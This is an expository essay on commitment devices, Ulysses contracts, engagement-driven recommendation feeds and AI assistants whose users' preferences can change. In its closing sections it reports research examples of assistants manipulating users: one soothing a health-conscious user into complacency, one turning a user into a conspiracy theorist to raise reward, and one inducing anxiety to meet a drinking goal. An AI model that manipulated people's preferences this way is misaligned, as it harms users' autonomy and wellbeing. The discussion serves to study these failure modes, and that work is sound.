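A fall in demand makes sense if people realise that they would probably fail anyway. A contract with a penalty F is worth signing only if

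(p₁ − p₀) × B > (1 − p₁) × F

where B is the benefit of success, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without the contract and with it. Suppose a smoker stakes 500 pesos and the contract raises her chance of quitting from 15% to 34%. Her expected loss is 0.66 × 500 = 330 pesos, so quitting must be worth more than about 1,740 pesos to her. It almost certainly is, but a few extra gym visits might not pass the same test. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering their contracts made people worse off overall, and that paying people a fixed amount per visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

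People can also choose the wrong penalty. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes a later Philippine savings account in which clients promised to pay in regular instalments and set their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose substantially, but more than half of the clients defaulted.

A system that learns from commitment contracts should therefore check a signature against other evidence. It could offer the opposite contract, as Carrera and colleagues did, and give less weight to the signature of anyone who accepts both. It could also ask the person, once the restriction has ended, whether she is glad of it.

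### What binding costs when circumstances change

Even someone who is certain she will give in to temptation may have a good reason not to bind herself, because she may need her savings for a hospital bill. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), the economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos worked out how much freedom such a person should leave herself.

Suppose she will divide 100 between this month and next. Before the month begins, she values spending c this month at

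θ × u(c) + u(100 − c)

Here u is the value she gets from spending in a month, and θ is how urgent this month's needs turn out to be. She learns θ only when the month comes, but by then she gives next month only a fraction β of its earlier weight, so she maximises θ × u(c) + β × u(100 − c). A bank cannot write a contract that depends on θ, because only she can observe it, and when tempted she will exaggerate her needs.

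Amador and colleagues prove that, for many distributions of θ, the best arrangement is a minimum amount of saving. She can spend freely up to a cap and not at all beyond it. If θ* is the level of need at which the cap starts to restrict her, the best cap satisfies

average of θ over all cases above θ* = θ* / β

When her need is exactly θ*, she would spend exactly the cap even if there were no cap. She is undervaluing next month when she makes that choice, so beforehand she would have thought that amount right only for a greater need, θ*/β. The same cap applies in every month when her need is above θ*, so it should suit those months on average.

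For example, let θ be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2, and let u be the logarithm of spending.

| β | Share of months in which the cap restricts her | Cap | Spending in the neediest month, if free | Spending she would have approved beforehand for that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 65.6 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 62.5 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 57.1 | 80.0 | 66.7 |

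In the neediest month, her earlier and later selves both want her to spend more than even the best cap allows. The loss is small if she is only slightly tempted, but when β is 0.5 she gets 57.1, although her earlier self would have approved 66.7.

A refusal to sign could therefore come from someone who is never tempted, from a naive person, or from a sophisticated person whose needs are hard to predict. An assistant that holds someone to a spending plan should allow ordinary variation and be strictest about the largest departures. It could do better than the bank if it could verify some emergencies, for instance by seeing the hospital bill.

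### Telling temptation from uncertainty

Uncertainty can also produce choices that look like temptation. Suppose a promised reward might fall through at any moment, at a constant rate that the person does not know. If she thinks low rates are likelier than high ones, in the pattern of an exponential distribution with average k, the chance that the reward is still there after a delay D is

1 / (1 + kD)

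The biologist Peter Sozou derived this result in 1998. It is exactly the weight that a hyperbolic discounter gives a delayed reward, but this person feels no temptation.

The difference appears as time passes. With k = 1 per day, she takes 100 now over 110 tomorrow, because she gives tomorrow's reward only a 50% chance of arriving. Asked today to choose between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31, she chooses the 110. If the promise still stands on day 30, she has learned that it is fairly safe and gives it a 31/32 chance of lasting one more day. That makes the 110 worth about 106.6, so she still waits, whereas a hyperbolic discounter would change her mind and take the 100.

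The Philippine survey asked about today and about six months' time in a single interview, so it could not distinguish someone who expects temptation from someone who expects to learn something useful. The link between the survey answers and opening the account is better evidence of temptation, since someone who was only uncertain would want to keep her money available. A designer can separate the two more directly by letting people pay either to decide early or to decide late. Someone who expects to give in to temptation should pay to decide early, while someone who expects useful information should pay to decide late.

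Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, used this method to study why people who say they value privacy give away personal data for small rewards. He offered 357 people a coffee-shop voucher worth 7 dollars if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, and 5 dollars if they did not. They could decide at once or a week later, after learning more about the website. All the vouchers arrived on the same later date, so people who decided at once had a longer wait between their decision and the reward. In one group, waiting to decide reduced the value of either voucher by a dollar, and in another, deciding at once reduced it by the same amount.

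| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs 1 dollar | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding at once costs 1 dollar | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty therefore explains their behaviour better than temptation does. He points out that 14% paid to wait, while only 10% paid to lock in privacy, and that most people waited when deciding early was expensive.

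The data support this only weakly. The 14% and the 10% are 17 and 12 people, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of those who waited in the last group may have just wanted the extra dollar. Another 29% in that group paid a dollar to choose disclosure at once, which neither theory explains well, since they were not protecting their privacy or keeping their options open. They may have just wanted to finish, and some of the 12 who locked in privacy may have too. Cofone acknowledges that inconvenience probably affected the choices. Using larger sums and asking people why they chose as they did would make the method more reliable.

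An assistant could run a similar test with one user. If she often asks for a lock on her savings and never for a way to open it, temptation is probably her main concern. If she asks for both, it could offer a lock that opens after a day's delay, which is long enough for most temptations to pass and short enough for many emergencies.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast before the ship passes the Sirens, and to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder want a similar arrangement with their doctors. Someone who has repeatedly spent her savings and lost her job during manic episodes may know that she will feel wonderful when the next one starts and will refuse treatment.

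A psychiatric advance directive lets a person record, while well, how doctors should treat her in a crisis. She can name medicines she accepts or refuses, choose a hospital, and appoint someone to decide for her. A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, also authorises treatment or admission over her later objection. Washington State allows people to make a directive they cannot revoke while they lack the capacity to decide. Dutch law has recognised self-binding declarations since 2008, and a court can order care on the conditions the person set.

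Directives can also bar doctors from treating a patient. A Vermont law allowed courts to set aside a patient's advance refusal of medication if the state had committed her to psychiatric care. Nancy Hargrave, who had schizophrenia, challenged the law, and in 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that it discriminated against people with mental illness.

Many patients like the idea. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2006) surveyed about a thousand people receiving public mental health care in five American cities. They reported that only 4% to 13% had a directive, depending on the city, but 66% to 77% would want one if someone helped them write it. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments on self-binding directives from 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain. 463 (82%) were in favour, and most of them explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Some of the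 65 who were against said that their thinking during episodes was valid.

Approving of self-binding is different from having gone through it, and the respondents may not be typical because they chose to take part. Research on ordinary involuntary admission suggests what people might say afterwards. William Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed psychiatric patients at admission and again after discharge. About half of those who first said they did not need to be in hospital later said they had needed it. But coerced patients were not generally grateful for the coercion, so a person can accept that a decision was correct and still resent how others imposed it.

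The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser opposed enforceable Ulysses contracts in the 1980s, partly because they could let doctors confine people who did not meet the usual legal conditions. This objection is serious because the contracts are most useful early in an episode, when the person may still understand her situation and reason about it. Doctors who act then overrule someone who would normally have the right to refuse, but if they wait until she clearly lacks capacity, she may already have lost her money and her job.

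The case for the earlier decision is still fairly strong in bipolar disorder. The person usually writes the directive after several episodes, so she knows what she is deciding about. She also recovers, and can then keep, change or revoke the directive. Her preferences reverse repeatedly, and after each recovery her doctors can ask her again which ones she endorses.

### Margo's happiness and her earlier wishes

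Dementia removes that chance. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a medical student's account of Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She opened her mystery novels at random pages, painted the same picture every day and loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, before her illness, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease once she had dementia, and she then caught an easily curable pneumonia.

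Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life as a whole good. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thought she could no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view is the only one there is. If she had believed that years of dementia would spoil her life, keeping her alive would harm her by her own standard, however cheerful she is.

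Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that Margo signed without knowing what her life with dementia would be like. Healthy people often imagine it as constant misery, and Margo can no longer correct that mistake. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. She argued that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life and would lose it if they followed what she signed.

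In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's claim about capacity. She argued that many people with moderate Alzheimer's can still value things, even if they can no longer plan how to pursue them. For example, a patient may be proud to take part in research because she wants to help others. On this view, Margo might still have critical interests, and they might differ from those in the document.

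Dworkin's argument works best for wishes that do not depend on predicting how dementia feels, such as a religious objection to a particular treatment. It is much weaker for a directive based on a fear of misery, because Margo's earlier self did not know she would be happy. She also lacked two advantages of the person with bipolar disorder, who has already been through the state her directive covers and will judge the result after she recovers.

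### Assistants that hold users to their intentions

Existing AI assistants deal with much smaller decisions. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) built one that helps people stay on task at a computer. The user types an intention, such as "study", and answers up to two clarifying questions. Every two seconds, a language model compares the intention with a screenshot, the name of the application and the web address, and scores how far the user has strayed, from 0 to 1. When the user seems distracted, the assistant sends a notification suggesting a return to the task. The user can dismiss it or report that it was mistaken, and the assistant uses these reports to improve its later judgements.

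Choi and colleagues chose reminders over blocking after interviewing 11 frequent computer users. Seven of the eight who had tried productivity software were dissatisfied with it, mainly because its fixed rules did not adjust to what they were doing. One had to turn her blocker off entirely to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time than before.

In a three-week trial, 22 people used the assistant, a simple reminder program and a program that only recorded their activity. They were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminders. Their ratings of how well they had followed their intentions rose slightly, from 4.23 to 4.44. A language model also produced the off-task figures, so part of the improvement may come from people learning to avoid what a language model classifies as distraction. The participants' own ratings are better evidence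 that the assistant helped them, though they show a smaller benefit.

The assistant puts the intention the user typed at the start of the session ahead of what she does later, and it may not recognise a good reason to do something else. To test how well it detects distraction, Choi and colleagues created examples by pairing recordings of one task with the stated intention from another. The assistant classified 87.8% of the examples correctly. But someone who abandons an essay to answer an urgent message would look the same as someone who was merely bored. Such mistakes are only briefly irritating because the user can dismiss a reminder or end the session, but they would be far more harmful if the same system locked her computer.

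Some legal scholars would make AI systems fiduciaries, with a duty to look after their users like that of a trustee or doctor. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes an obedience model, in which the fiduciary follows the user's instructions, from a best-interests model, in which it uses its own judgement on her behalf. The obedience model does not determine which instruction to follow when she asks at night for something to be locked away and in the morning for it to be unlocked. The paper favours the best-interests model, partly because users cannot foresee or monitor everything a complex system does.

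The paper also suggests how a fiduciary could correct impatience. The fiduciary would infer a user's reward function assuming she discounts at one rate, then use the same reward function with a more patient rate to advise her. Suppose she values next year's money at 85% of this year's. She would spend 100 now rather than wait for 115, which is worth 97.75 to her. A fiduciary using 95% would value the 115 at 109.25 and recommend waiting.

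But if this user discounts every year at the same rate, her preferences are consistent, and the adviser is only replacing her degree of patience with its own. To correct a reversal, it should remove the extra weight she gives to the present without changing her long-run discount rate. It also has to know whether her circumstances have changed. Otherwise, when she withdraws her savings to pay for an operation, it will mistake the withdrawal for impatience and advise against it.

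## Recommendation feeds: users who watch more than they want to

Companies that run recommendation feeds rarely have a stated intention or a signed contract to go by. They observe what people click on and how long they stay, then rank content by the engagement they expect it to get. This treats engagement as a revealed preference and assumes that someone who watches videos for three hours wanted to watch for that long. But in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most people offered time limits chose to restrict their own phone use.

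One common explanation for why users watch more than they want to is that companies profit from attention whether or not their users are happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem would remain even if a company cared only about its users' welfare. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

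### A model of one session

In the model, a user sees one item after another. An impulsive "system 1" sometimes carries the user on to the next item automatically. Otherwise a reflective "system 2" decides whether to continue, and it also decides whether to visit the platform at all. Four quantities describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
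- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead of watching one item.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these is worth v − W. After that, system 2 gets nothing from the content and loses W on every further item. The user leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to system 1, so the session runs on for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Therefore

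expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the length is 5 + p/(1 − p) and the net value is 5 − p/(1 − p).

| p | Length if the user visits | Net value of a visit | Length the company observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 | 0 |

The last row shows no viewing because the sophisticated system 2 foresees the long session and keeps the user away. At p = 5/6, a visit lasts 10 items and has no net value to the user, and above that the user stays away. A company that kept making its content more moreish would see sessions grow from 5 items to 10, and then visits would stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the content that maximises engagement gives the user a net value of zero. They suggest this is why people who announce they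 are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

### When engagement tracks welfare

Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If p is 0 and the company raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 by finding content that stays interesting for longer, sessions grow from 5 items to 10 and their net value rises from 5 to 10. With q = 0.8 and p = 5/6, sessions are also 10 items long but have a net value of 0, so the company can't distinguish the two cases by session length.

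Some moreishness may be worth having if the content that appeals to system 1 is also more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + p and the other numbers stay the same. The net value then rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, and falls to zero at about p = 0.9. A company that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions last more than 14 items.

Engagement can be a poor measure of welfare even when the user has no impulses to resist. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest when one short video would have taught them the same thing. With p = 0, q = 0.9 and v = 1.2, a session lasts 10 items but is worth only 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or it holds system 2's interest for longer but is worth less per item. If no content is very moreish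 and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

A company can't tell from session lengths alone whether these conditions hold. Surveys are too sparse to guide every recommendation, but they can show whether changes that lengthen sessions also make users more satisfied. Companies can also count the people who stay away. Suppose users differ in what else they could be doing, so that W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.9 lengthens each visit from 6 items to 9 and then 14, but the share of people who visit falls from 100% to 61% and then 21%. Average viewing across everyone falls from 6 items to 5.5 and then 3.

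A company can also use suggested breaks to test whether impulse is keeping users in a feed. If many users leave as soon as they reach a break, that is some evidence that it was. A break is like an item that has no value, doesn't appeal to system 1 and doesn't use up system 2's interest. If one item in five is a break, the net value of a visit rises from −4 to 1.2 when the other items have p = 0.9, and from 1 to 2 when they have p = 0.8. When they have p = 0.5, it falls from 4 to 3.1, because the breaks mostly interrupt people who want to be there.

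### Why system 2's preferences count

The model measures welfare only by system 2's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they take the perspective of the long-run self and treat its preferences as the person's actual ones, so system 2's authority is an assumption. If each of the nine extra items at p = 0.9 instead gave the user 0.6 of pleasure that system 2 ignores, the visit would be worth 5 − 9 × 0.4 = 1.4. A user who stayed away would then be missing something good, though their behaviour would be the same under either assumption.

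System 2 decides whether to visit before any temptation begins, so Bernheim and Rangel's objection to favouring decisions made in advance applies here too. As with Alice's lunch, the stipulation is more convincing if the user later regrets the session than if she is glad of it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much Netflix's recommendations add to viewing. It makes no precise claims about consumer welfare, because people could be watching more for different reasons, which have different implications for their welfare.

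### How users can redirect a feed

The user in this model can only stay or leave. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) considers users who try to change what the feed offers them. In one of his examples, someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. System 2 decides whether she accepts a recommendation, and system 1 determines how long she then listens. Users commit to a strategy, such as accepting the singer's songs one time in three, and the algorithm responds with whatever maximises engagement. Shirali justifies having users move first on the grounds that companies have enough data to infer how users behave.

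Suppose tempting content keeps her watching for 10 steps and valued content for 4. If she accepts tempting content with probability f, it produces 10f steps of engagement on average. The algorithm gets more engagement from valued content only if 10f is less than 4, which means she accepts tempting content less than 40% of the time. This threshold depends on how long each kind of content keeps her watching, not on how much she values it.

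Staying below 40% is necessary but not always sufficient, because the algorithm can't distinguish her at first from users who do want the tempting content. If there are enough of those users, it will start by recommending that content whatever she does, and she has to refuse it to show that she is different.

Refusing has a cost, since she gets something out of the tempting content too. Say it is worth 8 to her and the valued content is worth 10. If she refuses once, she loses 8 now and gains 2 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ per step, refusing is worthwhile if

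10γ / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

which requires γ to be above 0.8. Shirali measures foresight by the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), so she has to look more than five steps ahead. In general, the critical horizon is the value of the better content divided by the difference between the two values. A user with a shorter horizon accepts everything and goes on losing 2 at every step. If the tempting content were worth 9.5, the critical horizon would be 20 steps, so small losses are the hardest to escape even though they add up over years of use.

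A button that takes a little effort to press can shorten the critical horizon. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.2. People who want the tempting content have no reason to press the button, so the algorithm can identify what kind of user she is from a press. She no longer has to refuse all tempting content to show this, and can accept it just under 40% of the time. Her first step is then worth about 0.4 × 8 − 0.2 = 3 instead of nothing, and the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

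Shirali's results are purely theoretical. He assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. His users also have more control than many real ones, because their system 2 can always turn down a recommendation. People who most need to redirect a feed may be the least able to refuse more than six tempting items in ten. They may also keep putting off refusing, because it is hard now and helps later, like the unpleasant work in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example.

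People do seem to try, however. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that users change their behaviour to shape what they will see later, and mentions tutorials that teach people to "train" their feeds. Their choices therefore depend partly on what they believe about the algorithm and how far ahead they look. Someone may skip a song she would enjoy because she doesn't want twenty more like it. A system that records the skip as dislike makes the opposite mistake to the host with the chips, but it too reads an action directly as a preference.

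### Evidence from Twitter and X

Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows engagement to be a good or a bad guide, so only data can show which it is on a given platform. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's engagement-based ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and, for comparison, the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

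Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). According to Twitter's own experiments, the engagement-based ranking increases the time people spend on the platform, which is the measure the company optimises, even though users say they are barely more satisfied with the content.

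These results are averages over a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They show that engagement and stated preferences differ, but not that individual users had conflicting preferences, since nobody asked the same person about the same tweet during a late-night session and again the next day.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that the type of engagement matters. They asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts ran slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The next table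 compares what the algorithm promoted with what users did themselves.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People often reply to posts because they disagree with them. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring a user more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. They have little data on it, because only 149 participants produced usable engagement records and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. In a replication, the correlation became slightly positive for Republicans but stayed negative for Democrats.

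If the explanation is right, a company could reduce the conflict by giving less weight to replies and more to likes and reposts, without asking users anything. Follows, likes and reposts are also revealed preferences, but people seem to use them more deliberately.

### Young adults designing a news feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares what people did with what they said they wanted. Twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 each spent one minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts and reacting naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with those sources more than with unreliable ones.

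This can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who didn't have one. They mainly studied how people would close it. In interviews, participants chose one of three fictional users, such as an 18-year-old with no settled politics, and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. Most prioritized accuracy and a balance of viewpoints. Kim and colleagues also ranked the 15 posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, by a moderately large margin (0.67 standard deviations).

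The comparison exaggerates the conflict within any one participant. The engagement ranking reflected what Facebook users in general had reacted to, and the participants were choosing for someone else. People may choose fact-checks for a fictional teenager but scroll past them in their own feeds. The exercise is better evidence of what participants think a good feed should contain than of what they want to read.

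### How stated preferences mislead

Two of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted to build trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. They ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement-based algorithm would. A system that copied their selections would not give them the feeds they wanted, and one that followed their stated values would need another source of information about which outlets are reliable. Kim and colleagues used ratings from companies that assess news sources.

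Milli and colleagues found a more troubling problem when they re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. They had fewer attacks on the user's own side but about as many on the other side.

This was an exploratory analysis, and the algorithm had picked about half of the tweets, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many ties for the designers to break. Milli and colleagues broke them at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility towards political opponents, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. Much of the improvement therefore came from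 a value that the designers had added.

System 1 does not cause all of this partisanship. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to members of their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own race or religion on impulse and reject that bias on reflection, but favour their own party deliberately. Extrapolating from a user's reflective preferences would then correct the racial or religious bias but could strengthen the partisan one.

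Stated ideals can also leave out enjoyment. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one set of models to predict which articles people would actually want to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They then recommended an article to each of 6,488 people. The two kinds of model disagreed for 2,504 of them. One might pick an article on a paternity scandal and the other an article on personal finance. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had not chosen it, so the ratings include those of unwilling readers.

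| Result (ratings from 1 to 7) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The title's claim that users were better off is based on their own impressions after reading a single article. Someone who has just read about pensions may feel better off without saving any more. The higher rating for using the service again is also a stated intention, though a company could check it by seeing who comes back. A designer who counts only clicks and enjoyment would recommend the scandal, while one who counts only what people endorse would recommend the finance article. Readers gave up some pleasure for something they thought more worthwhile, but the ratings don't show how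 much pleasure it was worth giving up.

A feed doesn't always have to choose for its users. The listener in Shirali's example wants calm music while she works and the singer when she relaxes, so a feed could serve both preferences by asking which kind of session she was starting. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants similarly suggested letting users switch between algorithms. The company would still need a rule for when she chooses calm music but asks for the singer ten minutes later. It could require one extra click to switch, which would slightly discourage an impulsive change without getting in her way if she had finished work early.

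## An assistant whose user changes: choosing which preferences to serve

A listener who asks for the singer instead of calm music can change her mind again the next day. An assistant that works with someone for months or years has a harder problem, because the person may change permanently and the assistant may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a user called Alice (not the Alice of the doughnut shop). She has health problems, so she tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

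Alice's order for a burger could have several explanations. If she is only hungry, the assistant has some reason to honour her first instruction, which resembles a Ulysses contract. But she may have recovered, or decided that she would rather enjoy her meals. Carroll and colleagues also describe a more troubling possibility, in which developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her until she stops worrying and is content with her diet, though the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

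### A model in which the user's preferences can change

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. A single fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" the user could be in. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

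- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the user's possible cognitive states
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a user in cognitive state θ would give to that step

The system can influence the user because T lets its actions change θ as well as s. Each reward function can also score steps when the user is in a different cognitive state. For example, the reward function Alice has when she wants to be healthy can score what she eats later, when she is hungrier.

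The user's cognitive state, θ, includes whatever affects their evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. The model therefore represents a recurring reversal, a lasting change and successful manipulation all as changes in θ.

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function that the user could come to have. If some policy is best according to all of them, the designer can use it without choosing among them. Otherwise, the designer has to decide which reward functions count. Whatever the designer decides, the problem can then be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with one reward function, provided that the state includes the full history, so the possibility of rewriting it doesn't favor one decision over another.

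### Serving the preferences of each moment

One natural choice is to score each step by the preferences the user has at that step, since those are the preferences the user has when experiencing it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They say recommendation systems trained to maximise long-run engagement come close to it, because users click or leave according to how they feel at the time.

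They test the idea on Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob begins with ordinary opinions, and scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. One step of exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further step at 100. If the assistant does nothing at any step, he returns to his original opinions.

| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
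|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

At any horizon longer than two steps, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he strongly objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic problems with two reward functions, in which the user never changes back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

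Maximizing real-time reward can even mean acting against a preference that the user never loses. In another of their examples, a user scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, he scores them at 25 and 20, so he still prefers to be left alone. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, but influencing him first and then leaving him alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. The system earns more by influencing him because he then scores both options higher. This is an improvement only if 25 points from one version of him are worth more than 5 from another, and his choices don't show that they are.

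A designer could try to remove the incentive by making the system consider only the current step, which Carroll and colleagues call myopic reward. This protects Bob at the start, because −100 is less than 10, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. A myopic system also chooses clickbait, which people like at first but makes them lose trust in its recommendations. A system that looks further ahead can take that loss into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. So lengthening the horizon prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others.

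It also isn't always clear whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video site recommends whichever item it predicts will lead to the longest session, and repeatedly retrains its predictor on what users did. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this retraining leads to the policy that a long-term planner would choose, even though each recommendation looks like a single choice.

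### Judging from the end or from the beginning

People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is the argument for scoring every step by the user's last cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call this final reward. But it gives the system the most freedom to manipulate, because the user's earlier objections don't count. Even with a single step, the system would convert Bob, since he would then score the step at 100. The assistant that soothed Alice would also score well under final reward.

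Scoring everything by the user's first cognitive state, or initial reward, seems to remove the incentive to change the user, because doing so no longer changes the scores. This protects Bob if he begins with his original opinions, but if he begins as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and convert him back if he recovers. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward function from a patient's first session could likewise keep encouraging harmful patterns of thought because the patient endorsed them at the time.

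Serving someone's initial preferences can change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, because the initial Derek would have wanted that. Carroll and colleagues point out that such examples can be made as bad as one likes by supposing that the later Derek hates poetry even more.

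Parfit discussed two theories of what it is rational to want. Under the present-aim theory, a person should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly equivalent to initial reward. Under the self-interest theory, a person should do what will be best for them in the long run. An assistant can't apply the self-interest theory to Derek until it settles whether a life spent achieving his ambition and hating it is better than one spent wishing he were a poet.

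In another example, an assistant satisfies only the letter of a request. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. Charlie's original reward function gives this result a perfect score of 0, compared with −1 before. But the anxious Charlie thinks he is still falling short and scores each day at −5.

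### Preferences without the assistant's influence, and ideal preferences

To avoid corrupting the user's judgement, an assistant could follow the natural-shifts objective, which scores each step by the preferences the user would have had by then if the assistant had done nothing. This lets a person mature at their own pace. It doesn't help Derek, though, because he would have gone on dreaming of poetry if his assistant had left him alone, so an assistant following this objective would still make him a poet.

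A stricter version, constrained real-time reward, serves the user's preferences at each moment but forbids any policy that alters how those preferences develop. It protects both Bob and Derek, but it would also forbid most of what a good teacher or therapist does. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, it only allows the assistant to do nothing.

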